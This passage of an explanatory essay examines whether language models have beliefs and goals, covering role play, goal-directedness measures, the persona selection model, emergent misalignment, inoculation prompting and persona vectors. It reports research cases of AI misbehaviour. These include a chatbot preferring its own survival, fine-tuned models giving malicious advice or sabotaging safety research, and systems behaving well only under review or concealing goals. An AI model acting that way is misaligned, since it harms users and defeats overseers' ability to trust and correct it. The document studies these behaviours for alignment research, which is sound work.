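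He also compared a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering system, when both tell Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob knows that Alice asked the question and has some idea of what she wants to know. He can also check his answer in a book or argue about it with a friend. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan did not mind Alice remarking that BOT "knew" the answer. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody then tries to reason with the phone. But a chatbot's fluency tempts people to take such words literally and expect it to do the other things Bob can do.

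Some readers thought Shanahan was claiming that a next-word predictor could never have beliefs. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski objected that describing language models as only next-word predictors underestimates them and leaves straightforward questions about them unanswered. Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he had never held the reductionist view, and regretted the sentences that suggested it. He had also said in the 2022 paper that he did not rule out beliefs in such systems in principle. He was concerned with when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief", and he thought this depended on what the whole system could do.

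Shanahan gives the example of asking a text-only chatbot whether a pot across the room is full of water. The chatbot cannot go and look, and people learned to use the word "belief" for creatures that can look and then change what they say and do. As developers add vision, tools and bodies to a language model, there is less need to be cautious about the word. A pharmacy system that checks the stockroom records, finds less insulin than it expected and increases its order is a better candidate for having beliefs than the text-only chatbot. Many current systems use tools in this way, so Shanahan's original argument applies to fewer systems than it did in 2022.

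This argument from architecture is reasonable, because an engineer can see from the design whether a system has any way of checking its statements. But the engineer can tell much less from the design about what the system will do with the information. For example, a system whose goal is to win approval needs accurate stock records just as much as one whose goal is to get patients their medicine.

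### What role play permits

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed treating a chatbot as playing a character. Users can then describe the character's beliefs and goals in ordinary psychological words without attributing them to the underlying model. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The model's training text described many humans who wanted to live and many fictional machines that fought to protect themselves, so the model had plenty of material for playing such a character, whether or not anything in the system wanted to survive.

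Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to explain why they doubted that there was a single mind behind a chatbot's conversation. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. This would be hard to explain if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start. They noted that a system could avoid the problem by recording its choice in a hidden monologue, so the argument depends on how developers built the chatbot.

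They also suggested behavioural tests for three kinds of false statement:

- If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely when a user regenerates them.
- If it is playing an honest character but has wrong information, it will keep giving much the same answer. A model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup might always name France as the champions.
- If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may also be stable in one conversation but change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator could expose the dealer by playing both buyers.

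With these tests, calling a model "deceptive" helps predict its answers, even if no one has settled whether it really intends to deceive. The tests work less well on a deceptive model that tells everyone the same lie.

Role play may be a poor description of the pharmacy's system. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had only learned to predict text, and they said that further training with reinforcement learning might blur the distinction between the model and its characters. They also warned that the idea offers little comfort, since a system that only plays a thief can still empty a real bank account. For the hospital, the distinction matters mainly for prediction, because a goal built in by training would probably remain when the conversation changes, while a character might disappear.

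### Assumptions borrowed from humans

Researchers use human terms for these systems too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this with a program that hides the name of a system in a sentence and estimates whether "he" or "she" fits the gap better than "it". In a large archive of language research, the share of paper summaries with at least one sentence where a human pronoun fitted better rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. This shows that human-like descriptions became more common, but not how many were mistaken.

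Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind the words. They identify five, which cover how researchers train, align, test, interpret and use language models. For example, researchers often assume that a model should reason in words because people do, but in some experiments models pass their internal numbers directly into the next step. This can improve performance, but it also removes the written reasoning that people can monitor.

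Their claim about alignment bears most directly on values. They say alignment methods assume that a model must "explicitly reason about and implement human values" to be safe and helpful. Their examples include RLHF and Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles. They also cite Anthropic's character training, which used statements such as one about having a deep commitment to being good. Such training can have unintended effects, since a model that learns to sound caring may also learn to reassure users when it should correct them.

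It can also make a model's behaviour harder to interpret. Researchers investigating whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' values might look for signs of discomfort or hesitation in what it writes. But if developers have trained the model to write like a conscientious person, it might produce those signs whether or not it is pretending. The signs are then weak evidence for the same reason the pharmacy system's printed apology is.

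However, the claim about alignment seems too broad. Basic RLHF uses human preferences to decide which answers to reinforce, but it does not require the model to reason about values. The criticism applies better to methods that train a model on moral principles or descriptions of a good character.

Ibrahim and Cheng suggest writing detailed rules for the role a system plays, and borrowing methods from control theory, which engineers use to keep a machine's output within set limits. The hospital could require the system to keep between 7 and 30 days' supply of insulin and to get a signature for any order above £10,000. The hospital could check orders against these limits without asking whether the system cares about patients. This is probably a good idea whatever the system values. But if the manufacturer recalled a contaminated batch, a system that kept seven days' supply of it in the fridge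 would still comply. The system's values matter in the decisions that rules leave open.

Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that some human comparisons may be unavoidable because language models learn from human writing, and they do not want researchers to abandon such comparisons. But they object to calling a confident false answer a "hallucination", partly because the word hides the fact that the answer came from next-token prediction. A model's correct answers also come from next-token prediction, so this fact alone cannot explain why one answer is right and another wrong.

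### "It only predicts the next word"

People often argue that a language model cannot have some mental ability because it only predicts the next word. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only neurons firing. The argument works only with further evidence that a next-word predictor cannot have the ability in question.

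Millière and Buckner's point about mental abilities in general also applies to goals. Suppose the pharmacy has two language models. One places a full order every night, and the other places a full order only when a pharmacist will review it. Both produce their orders by predicting tokens, so the hospital cannot use that fact to predict which model will leave patients without insulin. Similarly, *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that three models with different training behaved differently in its experiments, and that next-token prediction does not explain why.

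The phrase may refer to the model's design, which makes it output one token at a time, or to its training to predict text. Neither specifies what the network learned to compute. Millière and Buckner argue that the architecture, training objective, model size and data often don't settle what a trained model can do. They also want experiments on its behaviour and internal workings.

Someone who avoids the fallacy still has to investigate whether a language model has goals, just as a person told that a box contains hammers and strings still has to find out whether it is a piano.

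### Apes have relatives

Frans de Waal calls the equivalent mistake about animals anthropodenial. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) describes Georgia, a chimpanzee at a research centre. When she saw visitors coming, she often filled her mouth with water and mingled with the other chimpanzees. She would wait with her lips closed, for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors when they came close. It is natural to say she intended to surprise them.

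De Waal has argued that when humans and other apes behave alike, we should expect similar mental processes to be responsible, because of their common descent. Humans and chimpanzees inherited much of their brain structure from the same ancestors, so if both plan a surprise, one inherited ability can explain both cases. A sceptic may need two separate mechanisms that happen to produce the same behaviour. Common descent therefore makes a human-like explanation of Georgia's behaviour more likely, even before anyone runs an experiment on her.

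Common descent makes a shared trait more likely, but observers still have to test for it. Humans have abilities that chimpanzees lack, and researchers who stress these differences also appeal to evolution. Smits, in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, accuses de Waal of replacing one dogma with another.

A language model has no common ancestor with humans. The nearest substitute is its training text, which humans wrote, but this gives weaker grounds for inferring similar causes from similar behavior. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for resembling people, so a close resemblance would be surprising without a shared cause. Developers train a language model to reproduce human text, so it would learn to write like a person who cares about patients whether or not it had copied whatever makes a person care. The inference would be stronger if training selected among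 human-like characters, as the persona selection model proposes.

AI models can be related to one another through shared starting weights. In the experiments on subliminal learning, a preference passed much more easily between models related in this way. If an inspector found that one model concealed its aims, this would be a good reason to check others developed from the same original, but a weaker reason to suspect an unrelated model, unless the two had been through similar training. Finding that the network itself works in a relevantly human-like way would be a third kind of evidence, and would make ancestry less important.

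### A test for attributing a goal

Attributing a goal to a system is reasonable if the goal predicts its behaviour in new situations better than a rival description does. Attributing a goal when a simple habit would predict better is anthropomorphism in the bad sense, and refusing to attribute a goal that predicts better is a mistake like what de Waal calls anthropodenial. This standard is close to Dennett's justification for the intentional stance, but adds the comparison with a rival description.

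Suppose insulin has always come in boxes of ten doses, and the manufacturer switches to boxes of five. If the system aims to keep patients supplied, it should order twice as many boxes. If it has learned to order the usual number whenever stock is low, it will not. The hospital writes down both predictions before the switch, giving a doubled order a probability of 90 per cent under the goal and 10 per cent under the habit. The system then doubles nine of its next ten orders. If the orders are independent, this result is

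**(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁸**

or about 43 million times as probable under the goal as under the habit.

The orders are unlikely to be independent, because a single learned rule about box sizes could produce all ten. Ten different changes would be a much better test than ten orders after one change. The hospital should also specify the goal in advance. Otherwise it could adjust the goal afterwards to fit any result.

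A system that wants the pharmacist's approval would also double the order, so predicting a system's behavior correctly can show that it has a goal without showing which of several rival goals it is pursuing.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. The calculation has four steps:

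1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function that scores outcomes by the proposed goal.
2. Work out how agents pursuing that goal would behave at every level of success, assuming that they are otherwise as random as possible. This keeps extra assumptions to a minimum and allows for incompetent agents.
3. Find the level that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

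For a single decision with *n* options, the agents in the second step choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β represents how reliably they pursue the goal. The measure is then

**MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log p(action taken) − log(1/n)]**

where *p* is the probability the agent model gives to the action and the logarithms are natural.

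MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The prediction's average log score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

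The same calculation can compare two goals for the pharmacy. In this invented example, a pharmacist reviews half of all orders. System A always places a full order, while system B places a full order under review and a small one otherwise. The "supply" goal always scores a full order as 1 and a small order as −1. The "approval" goal uses the same scores under review and scores every order as 0 otherwise.

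| Orders included | Goal | MEG of A | MEG of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed only | Supply | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reviewed only | Approval | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All | Supply | 0.69 | 0 |
| All | Approval | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the hospital uses only reviewed orders, the measure cannot distinguish system A from system B, or the goal of supply from the goal of approval. The unreviewed orders provide the evidence that supply describes A's goal better and approval describes B's better, and the measure makes that comparison precise.

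MEG conveniently stays the same when all the utilities are doubled, and it is zero for any goal that the system's actions cannot affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the cheese-seeking goal. The score shows that the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it. This is similar to the effect of the minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance could fix this.

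When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of possible utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the area, the score for the official goal fell, because success became easier and so gave less evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best goal in the search stayed higher. The agent always headed for the area's nearest squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. The search could have returned a goal that the agent's designers had not written, even though the agent behaved perfectly by their standards.

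The result depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers choose to measure. If they include the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably can get the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. In the pharmacy, researchers would instead measure something the text affects, such as how many patients receive insulin. If they leave out an outcome the system is pursuing, such as higher sales for one manufacturer, its score may be low even though it is pursuing a goal.

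MEG also describes only the situations included in the calculation, and its value can change when circumstances do. Researchers can't calculate it from observation alone. They need to try out other policies in the same environment, which the hospital could do safely only in a simulation, and their experiments so far have used very small environments. MacDermott and colleagues thought that examining a network's internal algorithm might eventually reveal which outcomes it pursues, and that this description would remain accurate when circumstances change. They also hoped to apply MEG to a network's internal states, so that it wouldn't rely on behaviour alone.

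## 2022 to 2026: language models as simulators of human characters

To decide which goals to test a language model for, some researchers start from the goals of the people and fictional characters in its training text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, people who use a chatbot are mostly interacting with the Assistant, and if training has made it conscientious, they can expect it to act roughly as a conscientious person would.

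The three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and some of their evidence comes from Claude. They do not claim the idea is new. Jacob Andreas and a writer known as janus both proposed it in 2022, and the authors also credit Shanahan's work on role play and later pieces by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, Steven Byrnes and the blogger nostalgebraist.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah grant that language models have very different neural architectures from human brains, and that their training is quite unlike evolution or human learning. They base their expectations on what the training text contains and what training does with it, whereas Goertzel had based his on OpenCog's design.

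### How a text predictor comes to have characters

To predict text well, a model has to infer what the people in it know and want. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write when it had only been pre-trained. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that tracked David's desire for the job would continue this story better than one that tracked only which words tend to follow which.

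A language model can serve as a crude assistant after pre-training alone. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations, in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, before the user's request. This made another helpful reply the most probable continuation. Post-training adjusts the weights to make such replies more reliable. According to the persona selection model, the network still writes what it predicts the Assistant would write.

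Like Shanahan, Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals to the character and are more cautious about attributing them to the network. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss although he isn't real. Unlike Hamlet, the Assistant can take actions with real effects, such as ordering insulin in the pharmacy example.

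Some odd behaviour fits this account well. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would reward such claims, but they are easier to explain if the network was writing lines for a character modelled on human shopkeepers.

### Treating a training example as evidence

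The persona selection model comes with a rule for predicting the effects of training. For each example, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character. This works like Bayes' rule, with characters as the hypotheses:

**P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character, question)**

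Suppose the pharmacy's developer accidentally trains the system on records in which someone asks for a routine dose and gets a dangerously wrong one, with no warning. The table shows three possible characters across two such examples. All the numbers are invented.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of giving the wrong dose | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.03% |
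| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |

The malicious character was the least probable at first, but it became the most probable because it best predicted the wrong doses. A malicious character would also do things like insult patients or hide a shortage, so the developer should expect harmful behavior in tasks that the records didn't cover.

Suppose the question had instead been a request for a wrong dose to use in a quiz that teaches staff to spot mistakes. All three characters would probably comply. If each does so 90 per cent of the time, the example leaves the probability of each character unchanged.

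Real training adjusts weights and does not carry out this calculation. Marks and colleagues discuss the strict view that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) only reweights what a model already predicts, and they think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that resembles the pharmacy example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

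Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions with three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then gave every copy 44 prompts that might draw out malicious, illegal or unethical suggestions. Both sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, the subtle ones slightly more than the obvious ones, while the correct answers did not. For example, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

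Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment appeared again, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. They suggest that such training may activate a representation the model already has. After this training, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

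The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. This is consistent with fine-tuning having switched the model from one existing character to another, though any shallow change might be equally easy to undo.

Emergent misalignment spreads further in some cases than in others. Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0 per cent on their main measure of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A developer who finds that a model has learned to cheat has good reason to look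 for other problems, but can't tell from the cheating alone which ones to expect.

### Inoculation prompting

If a bad example does harm because of what it implies about the character, changing the context should reduce the harm. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested such a change in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on examples that included a short instruction to show the unwanted trait, then tested it without the instruction.

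Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model trained without the instruction used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model learned to reply in French.

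They then tried the method on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three sets of training data, one of them insecure code. The models still learned the narrow habits. A control instruction that resembled an effective one but did not mention flawed code did not reduce the broad misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain inoculation with the same reasoning as in the quiz example, that someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. This explanation fits an instruction to write insecure code better than it fits the "evil assistant" instruction, because a malicious character is still malicious when the instruction describes it that way. The "evil assistant" instruction may help because it confines the malice to a special context, so that training does less to change the Assistant the network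 portrays elsewhere.

Tan and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation, which is that the instruction makes the training answer less surprising. If the model gives the answer a probability *p*, a standard training step raises that answer's internal score by an amount proportional to

**1 − p**

If *p* is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the model changes less. This explanation is compatible with the persona selection model, but it applies just as well to writing in capital letters, where there is little need to invoke a character.

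One of their experiments tested whether an instruction has to elicit a trait to inoculate against it. They taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the facts.

An inoculated model could still show broad misalignment when told "You write insecure code", even though Tan and colleagues had not used that instruction in training. They call this result mysterious.

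### Characters inside the network

These experiments concern behaviour, and several different mechanisms could have produced it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is an additional network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on the 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning.
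2. Out of 2.1 million features, pick the 1,000 whose activity rose most.
3. Add each feature's pattern to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering, and see whether the answers become misaligned.
4. Examine the text that activates the most influential features.

Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which the behavioural test still detected no misalignment. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

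This is better evidence for the persona account than the behaviour alone, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. But the features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuned copy also misbehaved in its own pattern, and no pattern matched a single feature, so the results do not show the model turning into one particular villainous character.

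Runjin Chen and colleagues found similar directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that both instructions and training can shift a model along these directions, which suggests that fine-tuning on bad data and asking a model to play a bad character have partly the same effect. The "evil" vector breaks down into smaller features for behaviors such as insults and psychological manipulation, which are also active on pre-training text that illustrates those behaviors.

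Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied where persona features come from. Steering single features in four openly available models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with the influential features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

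### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the default helpful character in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role, using several wordings of the instruction. They averaged the model's activations for each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from roles such as consultant and reviewer to fantastical ones such as bard and ghost. The default character was close to the consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default character minus the average for all the roles.

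To find out whether post-training had created this direction, they steered pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama along it and had the models complete phrases like "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant's end produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore had a related meaning before post-training, although it later gained other associations, such as being an AI.

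The models did not always stay in character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant's end when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. Roles further from the Assistant's end tended to give more harmful answers to a later question, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

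Lu and colleagues then limited this drift. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, *v* the axis and τ the lowest position they allow along it:

**h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)**

If *v* has length 1, τ is 5 and the model is at position 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula raises the position to 5. At position 7, the minimum is 0 and the position doesn't change. With the best settings in Qwen and Llama, applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assigned the model a harmful role, without reducing scores on tests of ability.

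These findings give the hospital a reason to test more than routine orders, because a system that keeps its character through a thousand short requests might still lose it in a long conversation with a distraught nurse.

In the study, the consultant-to-ghost direction was very similar in the three models, although different companies had made them. Under the persona selection model, the likely explanation is that all three learned from large amounts of human text. But all three are also transformers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture.

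### Changing the text before training

A more direct test is to change the training text and see whether the resulting model behaves differently. Stories about AI are an obvious choice, because the network learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues report that when someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI goal. Claude's post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

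In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

Here the researchers controlled the models' training text, so the differences are good evidence that the text caused the behaviour. But these models are small by current standards, and a company's much longer post-training might remove more of the effect.

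### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Tice and colleagues tested whether writing about AI shapes how AI behaves, and the experiment with Alice and Bob tested an idea about inoculation. Either test could have failed. By contrast, Marks and colleagues call emergent misalignment surprising and show how their model accounts for it, but do not claim to have predicted it. They offer the same sort of explanation for a 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

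One reader objected that the post could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so it would also have seemed to fit if the fine-tuned models had stayed good-natured. The invented numbers in the pharmacy example illustrate the problem. If the careless character gives a wrong dose 50 per cent of the time instead of 5, then after two examples the careless character is about 90 per cent probable and the malicious one only about 10.

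The reply to this objection was that the insecure code did not look like ordinary carelessness. The model had to fill in a few missing lines of a program, and those lines always contained a vulnerability. This makes it more reasonable to infer malice, but the argument still depends on someone's judgement of what the code suggests.

Tan and colleagues found a case in which that judgement would probably have failed. They fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect. Few people applying the rule in advance would have seen the unpopular tastes as a sign of malice, but the researchers suggest that the model associates these tastes with bad intent. Even if they are right, predicting such cases requires measuring the model's associations before training instead of relying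 on one's own.

After narrow, harmful fine-tuning, a model may give misaligned answers to some questions and aligned answers to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the questions before this training could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### The comparison with children returns

Marks and colleagues recommend that developers think about training in a way "not unlike how parents, teachers, developmental psychologists" think about children. Children learn to bully if adults praise them for bullying, but they learn to act if the praise is for playing a bully in a school play. Marks and colleagues see the same difference between rewarding a model for insecure code that nobody asked for and rewarding it for insecure code that someone requested.

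They give the example of a company that wants its model to keep its instructions confidential. The company could train the model to say that it has no instructions, or to say that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, so the rule predicts that rewarding it will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

Armstrong objected to comparisons with children in 2012 because nobody had identified anything in the machine that would respond to upbringing as a child does. The persona selection model fills this gap with the character models that a network acquires from human text. It also implies that, while a child may become kind because somebody was kind to it, a language model learns that its character is kind from answers that a kind person would give, whether or not the developer is fond of it.

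The model also helps somewhat with Armstrong's four cases. A network that has learned from human writing is less likely to miss something too obvious for anyone to teach, such as the fact that outpatients are patients. Research on persona drift gives developers a way to look for changes in behaviour outside the usual setting. Concealment remains a problem, because human text describes many ambitious people who behave well only while they are supervised. The hospital has better reasons than before for its prior odds, but the thousand approved orders still do not change those odds.

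### The actress in the bar

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained on human text need not have a human-like mind. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. Learning this would not make her drunk, and if it did, she would confuse one customer with another and her predictions would get worse. In their view, training a network to predict many different people would likewise tend to keep it from becoming like any one of them.

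They anticipate the reply that people predict anger in others partly by feeling some of it themselves. They answer that this works for people because their brains are similar. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain to use as a template, so it probably predicts anger in another way. If a company trained a model to express only noble sentiments, they write, "It wouldn't be real," and something unknown and not very human-like would lie behind the mask.

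This is a good argument against inferring from a network's writing that the network itself cares about patients, but Marks and colleagues attribute the caring to the character instead. The hospital mainly needs to know whether that character will continue to determine the orders. An actress with plans of her own might drop the part when nobody is watching, but a network that only predicts what the character would do has no such plans. The objection is therefore serious for the hospital only if training has given the network aims of its own.

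The story also fits pre-training better than post-training. The actress has to stay sober because she must keep track of everyone in the bar. Post-training rewards a model for playing essentially one part across conversations, so it puts less pressure on the model to keep the actress distinct from that part. This doesn't show that the distinction disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who expects the actress to become like her role needs a further argument, and nobody has yet measured whether she does.

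### Errors no person would make

Language models also make mistakes that look nothing like human ones. Some have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then changed its answer.

Marks and colleagues compare these mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Either way, the author is still writing the character. Marks and colleagues think that a model's strange mistakes are usually of the second kind, and that the network is still portraying a sensible Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well.

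This explanation is plausible for errors in counting letters. But if every non-human action is treated as a failed attempt at a human one, no behaviour could be evidence against the theory. Good intentions also wouldn't prevent a hospital's system from misreading a decimal and ordering the wrong quantity.

Differences in what models choose to do are harder to dismiss as lack of skill. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models choose different goals from people when both set their own goals while learning. Telling the models to act as human participants made little difference overall, and the results held when the researchers replaced the names of goals and actions with meaningless words. The task did not measure moral values, and an Assistant need not resemble an average volunteer in an experiment. Still, the result is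 a reason not to assume that a model that writes like a person will also set its goals like one.

### What the tools can find

Marks and colleagues caution that their evidence may be biased, because features that a model carries over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it develops later. If so, researchers would find mostly familiar characters even if the model also contained much that was unfamiliar.

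Wang and colleagues' method shows how this could happen. They trained their sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the important representations to form at that stage, so it was well suited to finding features that pre-training had created. Lu and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem when they compared the pre-trained Gemma with the finished one. They ran both on text that the finished model had written, which may have made the two look more alike.

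Other researchers have found features that exist only after post-training, often connected with refusals or with questions about the model's emotions. In one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the features. But a few features can still have a large influence, as the toxic persona feature did, though it was only one of 2.1 million.

### Is anyone behind the character?

The hospital also has to consider whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system that pursues goals. Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities:

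- On the **shoggoth** view, which takes its name from an alien monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while this serves them.
- On the **operating system** view, the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the **router** view, the network has a simple learned mechanism for choosing which character to play, and that choice can serve a goal that none of the characters has.

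They also consider that one human-like character might be playing another, or that the network might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant later goes bad.

In their example of a router, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, but it could also switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then be misleading its users even though Bob was telling the truth. A pharmacy system could similarly learn to play a careful character when a review is likely and a casual one otherwise. The hospital could examine both characters and find no desire for approval in either.

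Some observations count against the idea of a powerful shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" outside the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if the prompt were part of a computer file. It did not write a poem or pursue any other visible aim.

Another experiment shows that post-training affects more than what the Assistant says. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would calculate a probability with dice, and tails meant it would help to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of this test, the pre-trained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The post-trained network may have acquired preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters,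 or the network may have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle which explanation is right.

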